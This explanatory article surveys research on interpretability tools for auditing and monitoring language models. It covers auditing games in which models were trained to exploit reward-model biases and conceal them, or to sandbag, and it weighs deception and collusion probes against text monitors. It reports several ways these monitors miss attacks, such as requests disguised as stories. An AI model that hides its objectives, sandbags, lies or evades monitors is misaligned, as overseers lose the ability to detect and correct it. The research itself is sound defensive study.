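Anthropic staff produced all of these findings, on models whose weights outsiders can't examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but they can't repeat the audits of Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It has invested heavily in interpretability, and most of its steering experiments end with the reassuring conclusion that the new model is still at least as well aligned as older ones.

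The published incidents may also be unrepresentative, because they passed through several filters designed to find striking examples, and the cards don't give the number of searches that turned up nothing. Anthropic does report a fair number of failures, including SAEs that could not detect grader awareness, probes that disagreed with NLAs, and steering that had no effect in the financial crime test. Reporting these failures makes its successes more believable, but we still can't tell how often the tools would miss a serious problem, because nobody knows how many such problems the models had.

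Acting on the findings could also make later findings less reliable. Anthropic never rewarded or penalised a model directly for its feature activations or probe scores, but it sometimes fixed training problems that its internal monitoring had found. Doing this too often could cause the gradual leak that Amodei warned about.

Several of the cases concern evaluation awareness, so one error in measuring it could affect them all. The honeypots used on Sonnet 4.5 were machine-generated, so a feature for machine-generated text should be active on them whether or not the model represents the situation as a test. An NLA's output might likewise reflect an artificial style rather than a suspicion of being tested. The steering experiments are some evidence against this, because changing the features also changed the models' behavior. More realistic tests would reduce the problem, but Anthropic has not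 yet eliminated it. For Mythos 5, it built some scenarios from real Claude Code transcripts. These produced less evaluation awareness than any other test scenarios, but still more than real use did.

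## Tests of interpretability tools against black-box tools in audits

Auditing games have a known answer, unlike Anthropic's audits of Claude, so researchers can use them to measure how much a tool really helps.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic later used to test NLAs. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden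 objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. SAE features were one of several sources of evidence. Access to the training data also mattered, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as crucial to earlier successes on this model. When Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text, which would be little help with a flaw that no particular documents had caused.

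Investigators had a harder time in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a red team prepared ten model organisms and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the result showed that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. This supports the defenders' claim that outputs can be insufficient evidence, but it doesn't show that access to internals would have been enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that techniques that worked once the researchers knew the answers might not have won the game for the blue team.

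The game had ten models and one blue team, which was too few to estimate a detection rate. A team also can't play again once it knows the answers, so researchers who want to compare many tools need an investigator that can start fresh each time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator for this reason. AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, by combining two kinds of training data with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

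Half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described the model showing it in tests. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations in which another model acted it out, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do. So the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the others with KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and made the models more secretive.

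The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after writing 25,000 tokens. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers tested each tool 896 times.

| What the investigator had | Success rate, all models (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| Chat and a basic black-box tool (three tested) | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's simulated scenarios | 30.9 |
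| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat and scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Chat and honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3 |

The scaffolded tools use a helper model to write varied prompts. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, user persona sampling has the model write the user's side, and text completion gives the model raw text to continue. These methods are all black-box, but some require more than standard access. For example, outside auditors may be unable to make a company's model write the user's message.

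White-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had only the milder SFT training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering, which adds a direction meant to make the model more truthful, did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector that pushes a model towards confessing were among the strongest tools. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

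Well-chosen internal tools would thus have helped an investigator somewhat on the easiest models, but scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the same models. On models that had learned from conversations and undergone SFT, white-box tools averaged about the same as chat alone. On the KTO-trained models, they averaged 3.5 to 4 points worse than chat alone. Each of the four groups contains only 14 models, so differences of this size may not mean much.

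The researchers had also used 12 of the SFT-trained models to develop their tools, including the one sceptical of AI regulation, on which SAEs had their most striking success, so the tools may look slightly better on SFT-trained models than they would on unfamiliar ones.

These success rates do not measure how reliable an audit would be, because the investigator was told that its target had a planted behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor would need to know how often the same procedure would wrongly flag a sound model.

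### Having the evidence and using it

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check failed to help the investigator. They call this problem the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes for it.

Investigators often neglect good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, Haiku never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models, but an investigator with the basic version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. When the investigator could prefill the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

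A noisy tool can also distract an investigator from questions that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misbehaviour they had not learned. The investigator noticed that steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its limited budget on false leads.

Even a good clue doesn't tell an investigator what to ask next, as happened with the model that cheated at coding problems.

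The gap probably explains much of the difference between AuditBench and an earlier test of prefilling. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing its content. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender.

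The researchers applied each technique themselves and gave its output to a small language model, which had to guess the secret. Prefilling was among the most effective techniques in all three settings. In one prefill, the audited model had to continue an answer that began "My secret is:". The logit lens and SAEs also helped consistently, though less.

On AuditBench, by contrast, basic prefilling was no better than chat. Cywiński and colleagues had told their guesser what kind of secret to look for and had already chosen effective prefills, whereas Haiku had to think of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues had also included prefilled confessions in their training against disclosure. Cywiński and colleagues showed that both kinds of tool can extract a secret when researchers know what they're looking for, but AuditBench more closely matches an audit in which they don't.

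A more capable investigator might close some of the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the scaffolding did work that a better investigator could have done without it. But a better investigator would also learn more from ordinary questions, so using one wouldn't necessarily favour white-box tools.

### Why NLAs did better on Anthropic's benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Their investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. They gave it different combinations of four main tools: conversation with the model, SAEs, NLAs and a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report from each investigation. To count as a win, a report had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list odd habits.

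When the investigator had no access to the training data, NLAs raised the success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then ran the NLA across the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the habit as a known reward model bias. The SAE had features for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

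This is better evidence than the original game that an internal tool can find a motive without help from the training data. The researchers left the invented documents out of the NLA's training data, but they started the NLA from a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those documents. This setup is fair, since a developer auditing its own model could do the same. However, the NLA was drawing out something the model had learned from text, and a flaw that wasn't learned from such text might be harder to describe.

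The researchers also benefited from hindsight, because they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's particular biases but not the concept of reward-model bias. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would have no earlier finding to point to the right layer and might have to train several NLAs.

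The grading rules could also have favoured NLAs. Two of the researchers compared the grader's verdicts with their own on 22 reports, and added a rule crediting reports that established the model's awareness from its internals. This was reasonable, because the earlier rules had undervalued that evidence. But the grader knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor who read that a habit was a "known reward model bias" would have to decide whether to believe it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA descriptions are accurate about 64% of the time on general topics and 24% on specific quotes or numbers.

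NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that investigators found. They helped investigators see what the habits had in common. Most of AuditBench's models have a single behaviour to find and no deeper motive behind it, so this advantage would not show up there. The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest:

- AuditBench did not test NLAs. Its nearest equivalent, the activation oracle, was one of its best white-box tools.
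- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with conversation, SAEs and data searches. They did not compare them with the scaffolded black-box tools that came top on AuditBench.
- Marks and colleagues had used invented documents to teach their model about its biases. AuditBench's white-box tools also did best on models that had learned from documents.
- Sonnet could run the NLA on any reply it had obtained. AuditBench's activation oracle and SAE used activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts.

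The most important limitation is the lack of a comparison with scaffolded black-box tools. If many varied prompts would have made the model reveal its interest in reward models, the NLA's advantage over conversation would be another example of the elicitation confounder.

NLAs raised the investigator's success rate when it could search all of the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from before it becomes an assistant. With only the pretraining data, a simple search was likely to work, so the NLA was at best unnecessary. The investigator often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. With all the data available, it tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and looked in the wrong place.

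### Predicting what will change a model's behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used a system called CHIVE to find and test behaviours that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 replies to each.
2. An investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour in the replies.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways, collects new replies and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
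4. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they labelled a claim true only if the change was at least 50 points, and false only if it was at most 15. They then gave another model the original conversation and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some tests, the model could also call an interpretability tool up to five times.

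The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools did not help Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and NLAs made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but none of this helped.

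The predictors could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Otherwise the test would be pointless, because the correct answer is the result of an edit, and a predictor could make that edit and see the result. Changing the activations would come close to the same thing. The restriction is fair for measuring what tools reveal by reading alone, but it rules out steering, which provided some of the better evidence in Anthropic's audits. The best possible score is also unknown, because the results of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

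NLA descriptions led Opus to reverse its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour and 10% of those where it didn't, usually to a prediction of no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% where it had none, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one example from an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus estimated how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate.

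In another conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers. With these descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer, because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

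An NLA description stated the cause outright for three of the 479 claims (0.6%). Opus chose which tokens to examine and might have missed the best ones, but searching every token raised the figure to just 1.2%. Vaguer clues were more common. At least one description supported the claim in 47% of cases where the edit changed the behaviour, compared with 30% where it did not. Adding these clues to the prediction from the conversation alone improved the AUROC by 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what Opus could already read in the conversation.

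This agrees with the results on Pando's planted rules. An NLA isn't trained to explain how one part of a prompt affects a later answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activations may not contain the causal relationship at all, in which case better descriptions wouldn't help and researchers would need methods that trace a model's computation. They filtered out behaviours with vague or fragile causes, but putting these back didn't change the result.

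### Whether model organisms are fair tests

Activation oracles and SAEs had helped in several auditing games but didn't help here. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves something out of place in its activations. With the model that hints at a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model starts its reply but that the conversation never mentioned. A naturally occurring behaviour usually has a cause that is already in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, so the cause doesn't stand out. If they're right, some of the successes in auditing games come from how researchers make model organisms.

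Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by training the same behaviours into models in different ways. They trained 61 small models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. Most of the seven training methods added the quirk after the model's ordinary training, as AuditBench does. The most realistic method repeated one stage of the original training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), with some of the data altered to favour the quirk. In DPO, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

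A quirk that appears more often is easier to find with any tool, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of the realistic version. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a modified logit lens.

The results differed widely even between models that behaved alike. The training method that gave the most readable models varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The realistic method often produced less readable models than the others. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that has it, usually made the quirk far harder to find. These results are good reason to doubt that success on one set of model organisms will carry over to another, or to a flaw that arose in ordinary training.

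These results are weaker evidence that natural flaws would be hard to find in a real audit. The models are tiny by current standards, and the quirks are harmless. The researchers also ran the activation oracles on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A preference for Italian food might be undetectable in a conversation about astronomy but obvious when someone asks for a recipe. An auditor who tried more varied prompts might do better.

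Artificial training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check that a model organism has the planted behaviour and still resembles an ordinary model in other ways. It should keep its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and its reasoning and activations on unrelated prompts should look normal.

Many of Pando's models failed this test. In a sample of 80 car-buying models, chat quality fell to 86% of the original model's score. Their written reasoning scored 47% for how natural it looked, where 100% means a judge couldn't tell it from the original model's. The models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" often wrote nothing when asked to explain themselves, which also makes black-box questioning look worse. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage.

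Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that more realistic training often hides a quirk. Realism may mean different things in the two papers, since a model can keep its general abilities and still have learned its quirk in an artificial way. The sample of 19 models and three quirks is also too small to separate the effect of lost ability from differences between the quirks.

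The advice that Wang and colleagues draw from this is to use DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning and to avoid mixing in ordinary chat data without checking its effects. They also recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights after training, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller q repairs more of the damage but weakens the planted behaviour. The methods were also tested on models with biases that a medical system might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Here too, investigators' success at finding the bias varied with how well the model had kept its other qualities.

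Black-box tools, like white-box tools, can benefit from the artificial way test models are trained. AuditBench's best tool has a model continue raw text, and it did best on models that had learned their behaviour from raw documents. When the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users from Anthropic, it was probably reproducing its training conversations. A real hidden flaw might leave no such traces for prompts to bring out. On the AuditBench models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession, nine of the twelve black-box and white-box tools lowered the success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

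## Probes compared with monitors that read text

White-box tools have had mixed results in audits, but probes have a better practical record as monitors. Google DeepMind has built probes to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has built them to catch users seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer has to decide whether a probe is worth using when a second language model could read the conversation instead.

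### How a probe becomes an alarm

To train a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, researchers collect conversations and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the model on them and record its activations at a chosen layer. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, written a. A linear probe turns it into a score:

score = w·a + c

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and c is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

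Researchers usually find w by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability and adjusts w and c until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a simpler method for detecting lies, which subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as w.

The researchers then choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm. They run it on a fresh set of harmless conversations and pick a threshold that only 1% of them exceed, for example. This doesn't require any real attacks, which are scarce, but it does require enough harmless conversations. Gao gives a formula for the smallest number, m, that lets a developer be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α:

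m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The developer needs at least 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With only the minimum number, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch many attacks. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble those the probe will be used on.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

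A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe using every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a text monitor needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

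A text monitor is a separate network that has to process the whole transcript without reusing the work of the model it checks, so a monitor as large as that model could double the developer's costs. A probe reads activations the model has already computed. Gao measured the delay from copying out one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that it was undetectable for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight.

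Only someone who runs the model can make this saving, because an outsider who sees just the transcripts has no activations to use. Developers also generally have to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a text monitor can read transcripts from any model.

### Comparisons on harmful requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes distinguished high-stakes conversations from others about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but prompted monitors with 27 or 70 billion did better. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from those datasets improved the probes a lot, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. A developer could therefore make a probe much better by labelling some of its own traffic, but this would be harder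 for a danger that has not yet appeared in the traffic.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers set a harder test by training probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and testing them on several kinds of input, including prompts up to about a million tokens long. The table compares some of their probes with Gemini models prompted to act as text monitors. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. All figures are percentages.

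| Monitor | Overall error | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 2.04 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 2.21 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (text) | 3.71 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
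| Linear probe, average score | 6.18 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 |

The plain linear probe averaged its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely changed the average when it was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Using the highest moving average instead caught nearly all the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because longer prompts contain many more chances for a high score. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

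Another version of this probe had an overall error of 2.50% in the researchers' results, worse than both Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The best probes did not beat the better text monitors overall, but they came close at a tiny fraction of the cost. Training on labelled attacks gave the probes an advantage over the text monitors, which relied on a fixed prompt. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the text monitors.

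Cunningham and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they trained their text monitors for the task as well as their probes. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons out of a model, and set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of two text monitors and almost as well as the larger, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

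The probe's performance also depended on how it was trained. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat even the opening as suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and, during training, gave the most weight to the places where the scores were highest. They took the labels from a text monitor built from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe could have inherited that monitor's mistakes, but labels from their usual data gave similar results.

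### One real problem in 10,000 conversations

Gao tested a probe on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues' project. At one threshold, it caught 50% of high-stakes inputs and raised false alarms on 1% of the others. At a lower threshold, it caught 65% and raised false alarms on 2%. If the same rates applied to a million conversations, 100 of which contained a real problem, the first threshold would catch 50 of the problems and raise about 10,000 false alarms, while the lower one would catch 65 and raise about 20,000.

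The developer could use the probe alone, or use the lower threshold and send every flagged conversation to a text monitor. Suppose the text monitor catches 80% of the real problems it reads and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations.

| Arrangement | Real problems caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Conversations the text monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, higher threshold | 50 | about 10,000 | 0 |
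| Probe alone, lower threshold | 65 | about 20,000 | 0 |
| Probe with lower threshold, then text monitor | 52 | about 1,000 | about 20,000 |
| Text monitor alone | 80 | about 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the probe alone at the higher threshold, staff would investigate about 200 alarms for every real problem they found. Adding the text monitor, which has to read only 2% of the conversations, reduces this to about 20. The combination still misses the 35 problems the probe never flagged.

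The example assumes that the text monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the probe has also flagged it. In practice, the two may tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. If the text monitor wrongly confirmed 20% of the probe's false alarms, about 4,000 would remain, which is still far fewer than the probe alone would raise.

Anthropic's system is similar, but it combines both scores to make the final decision on exchanges the probe escalates. Cunningham and colleagues tried it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 queries in a million. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be mistakes, but the mistakes would affect at most one query in 2,000. The system cost about an eighth as much to run as an earlier version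 that used a small language model for the first check. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying to defeat it, attackers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions.

### Is a probe only a cheap classifier?

A skeptic can accept all these results and still deny that they support interpretability. A probe learns to reproduce labels, as a spam filter does, and its success shows only that the activations contain something that correlates with the labels. It doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. The probe's weights are also hard to interpret. Probes built on SAE features are easier to explain, but according to *GateWatch* (2026) they don't consistently outperform probes on raw activations.

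Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested probes that had seemed almost perfect at detecting AI agents that secretly colluded. They added agents that were told to collude but refused, and found that published detectors could barely distinguish them from the agents that obeyed. Their own best probe had an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction. The probe had mostly detected the instruction to collude, which a text monitor with access to the agent's instructions could have read.

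Defenders can reply that a probe improves safety if it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether people call it interpretability or ordinary machine learning. This is a good answer for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes, since their developers can measure how many attacks the probes catch. It doesn't help the case for mechanistic interpretability, because nobody had to explain the model's computations to build those probes.

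However, a developer who doesn't know what a probe detects will struggle to predict where it will fail. A collusion probe that responds to the instruction to collude would flag agents that had refused, and might miss an agent that decided to collude by itself. Better training data can fix some of these failures. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on the agents' own choices, it had an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was absent. Probes also detected agents that had acquired the goal of colluding through fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.995.

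### Why lies are hard to label

People can usually tell from a conversation whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Lies are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might still believe the claim is false, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the words without forming any belief about the sky. Labeling its claims as lies to train or test a probe would be correct only in the first case.

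*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. It focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Many apparent examples of this have simpler explanations. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no intention of making Alice believe anything.

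Role-play causes similar confusion. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But it also described its character's posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. When researchers asked the model who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

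A prompt might also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini was not lying.

People can often work out an animal's beliefs from its behaviour, because they have a fair idea of what it wants. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its behaviour could fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

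Researchers can label a response as a lie when the model's chain of thought says it intends to deceive the user, and these labels are fairly reliable. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest if the model doesn't write down its intent. A probe could score well on these labels by detecting only the lies that a text monitor could already catch, and researchers would learn nothing about the hidden ones.

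### How well probes detect lies

The best-known result on deception probes comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). They trained a linear probe on the activations of a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have raised false alarms on more than 1% of replies.

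Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) then tested detectors on *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies that models told because of a prompt or training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes did little better than chance in many of its settings. But they also examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, including some from *Liars' Bench*, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One was supposed to believe the user was a woman, but it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Some of the probes' apparent failures may therefore reflect errors in the labels.

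Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models and looked for the hidden belief in each model's chain of thought. One model translated a user's sentence into French with feminine endings because it believed the user was a woman, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's type of probe fell from 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt to 0.52 on lies that came from training. A new probe, which used activations recorded while the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

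A text monitor that could read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there. The comparison shows that the text monitor is better when a model writes down what it is hiding, but not whether a probe or a text monitor would be better when the model doesn't.

Training wasn't the only reason the probes did badly. Apollo's type of probe also scored close to chance when the researchers gave a model the same secret about the user's gender through a prompt instead of training. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably did make its task harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues had much better results with probes on models that concealed their goals, which suggests that performance depends heavily on the particular probe and lies.

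More varied training data may make probes more robust. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training. Training on several styles of text raised their average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles left out of training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception. Both approaches still need reliable labels, and probes can probably handle a new writing style more easily than a new reason for lying.

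Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach. The weak hope, which they think is plausible, is that a detector could help auditors find harmful behaviour even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying.

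Defenders can reply that a probe labelled a lie detector can still help an auditor find a dangerous model, even if it detects something other than lies. Researchers can test the probe for this use by checking whether it flags models that behave harmfully, without first establishing what those models believe. Passing this test would show that the probe can help find misbehaviour, but not that it detects lies.

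## Interpretability as a way to study alignment rather than certify models

A lie detector that misses many lies can't justify releasing a model, but it might still help researchers learn why the model lies. Assurance, which means judging whether a particular model is safe to release, requires a low miss rate because any flaw the tools miss remains in the released model. In alignment science, researchers study why a behaviour arises and what would change it, and for this they need only hypotheses that survive tests. If a tool suggests five explanations and four are wrong, experiments can eliminate the four.

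The interpretability team at Google DeepMind now favours alignment science. It thinks interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it looks for problems that don't require high-confidence explanations. The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model put a security hole into monitoring code, the team would ask whether the model was scheming or confused on that occasion, rather than whether it would ever scheme.

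Several of the skeptics' objections are weaker when interpretability is used to study alignment. An explanation of one incident needn't cover 99% of a model's performance, and a tool that misses half of all flaws can still help explain a known one. But Segerie's objection that simpler methods would work as well applies equally to this use. An explanation can also be wrong, or true of only one model. Mistakes become serious again once a developer acts on the explanation. For example, a team might release a scheming model after wrongly concluding that it had only been confused, which is the error that assurance is meant to prevent.

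### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment thoroughly enough to test these worries. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

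The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out the behaviour, and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the activations.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
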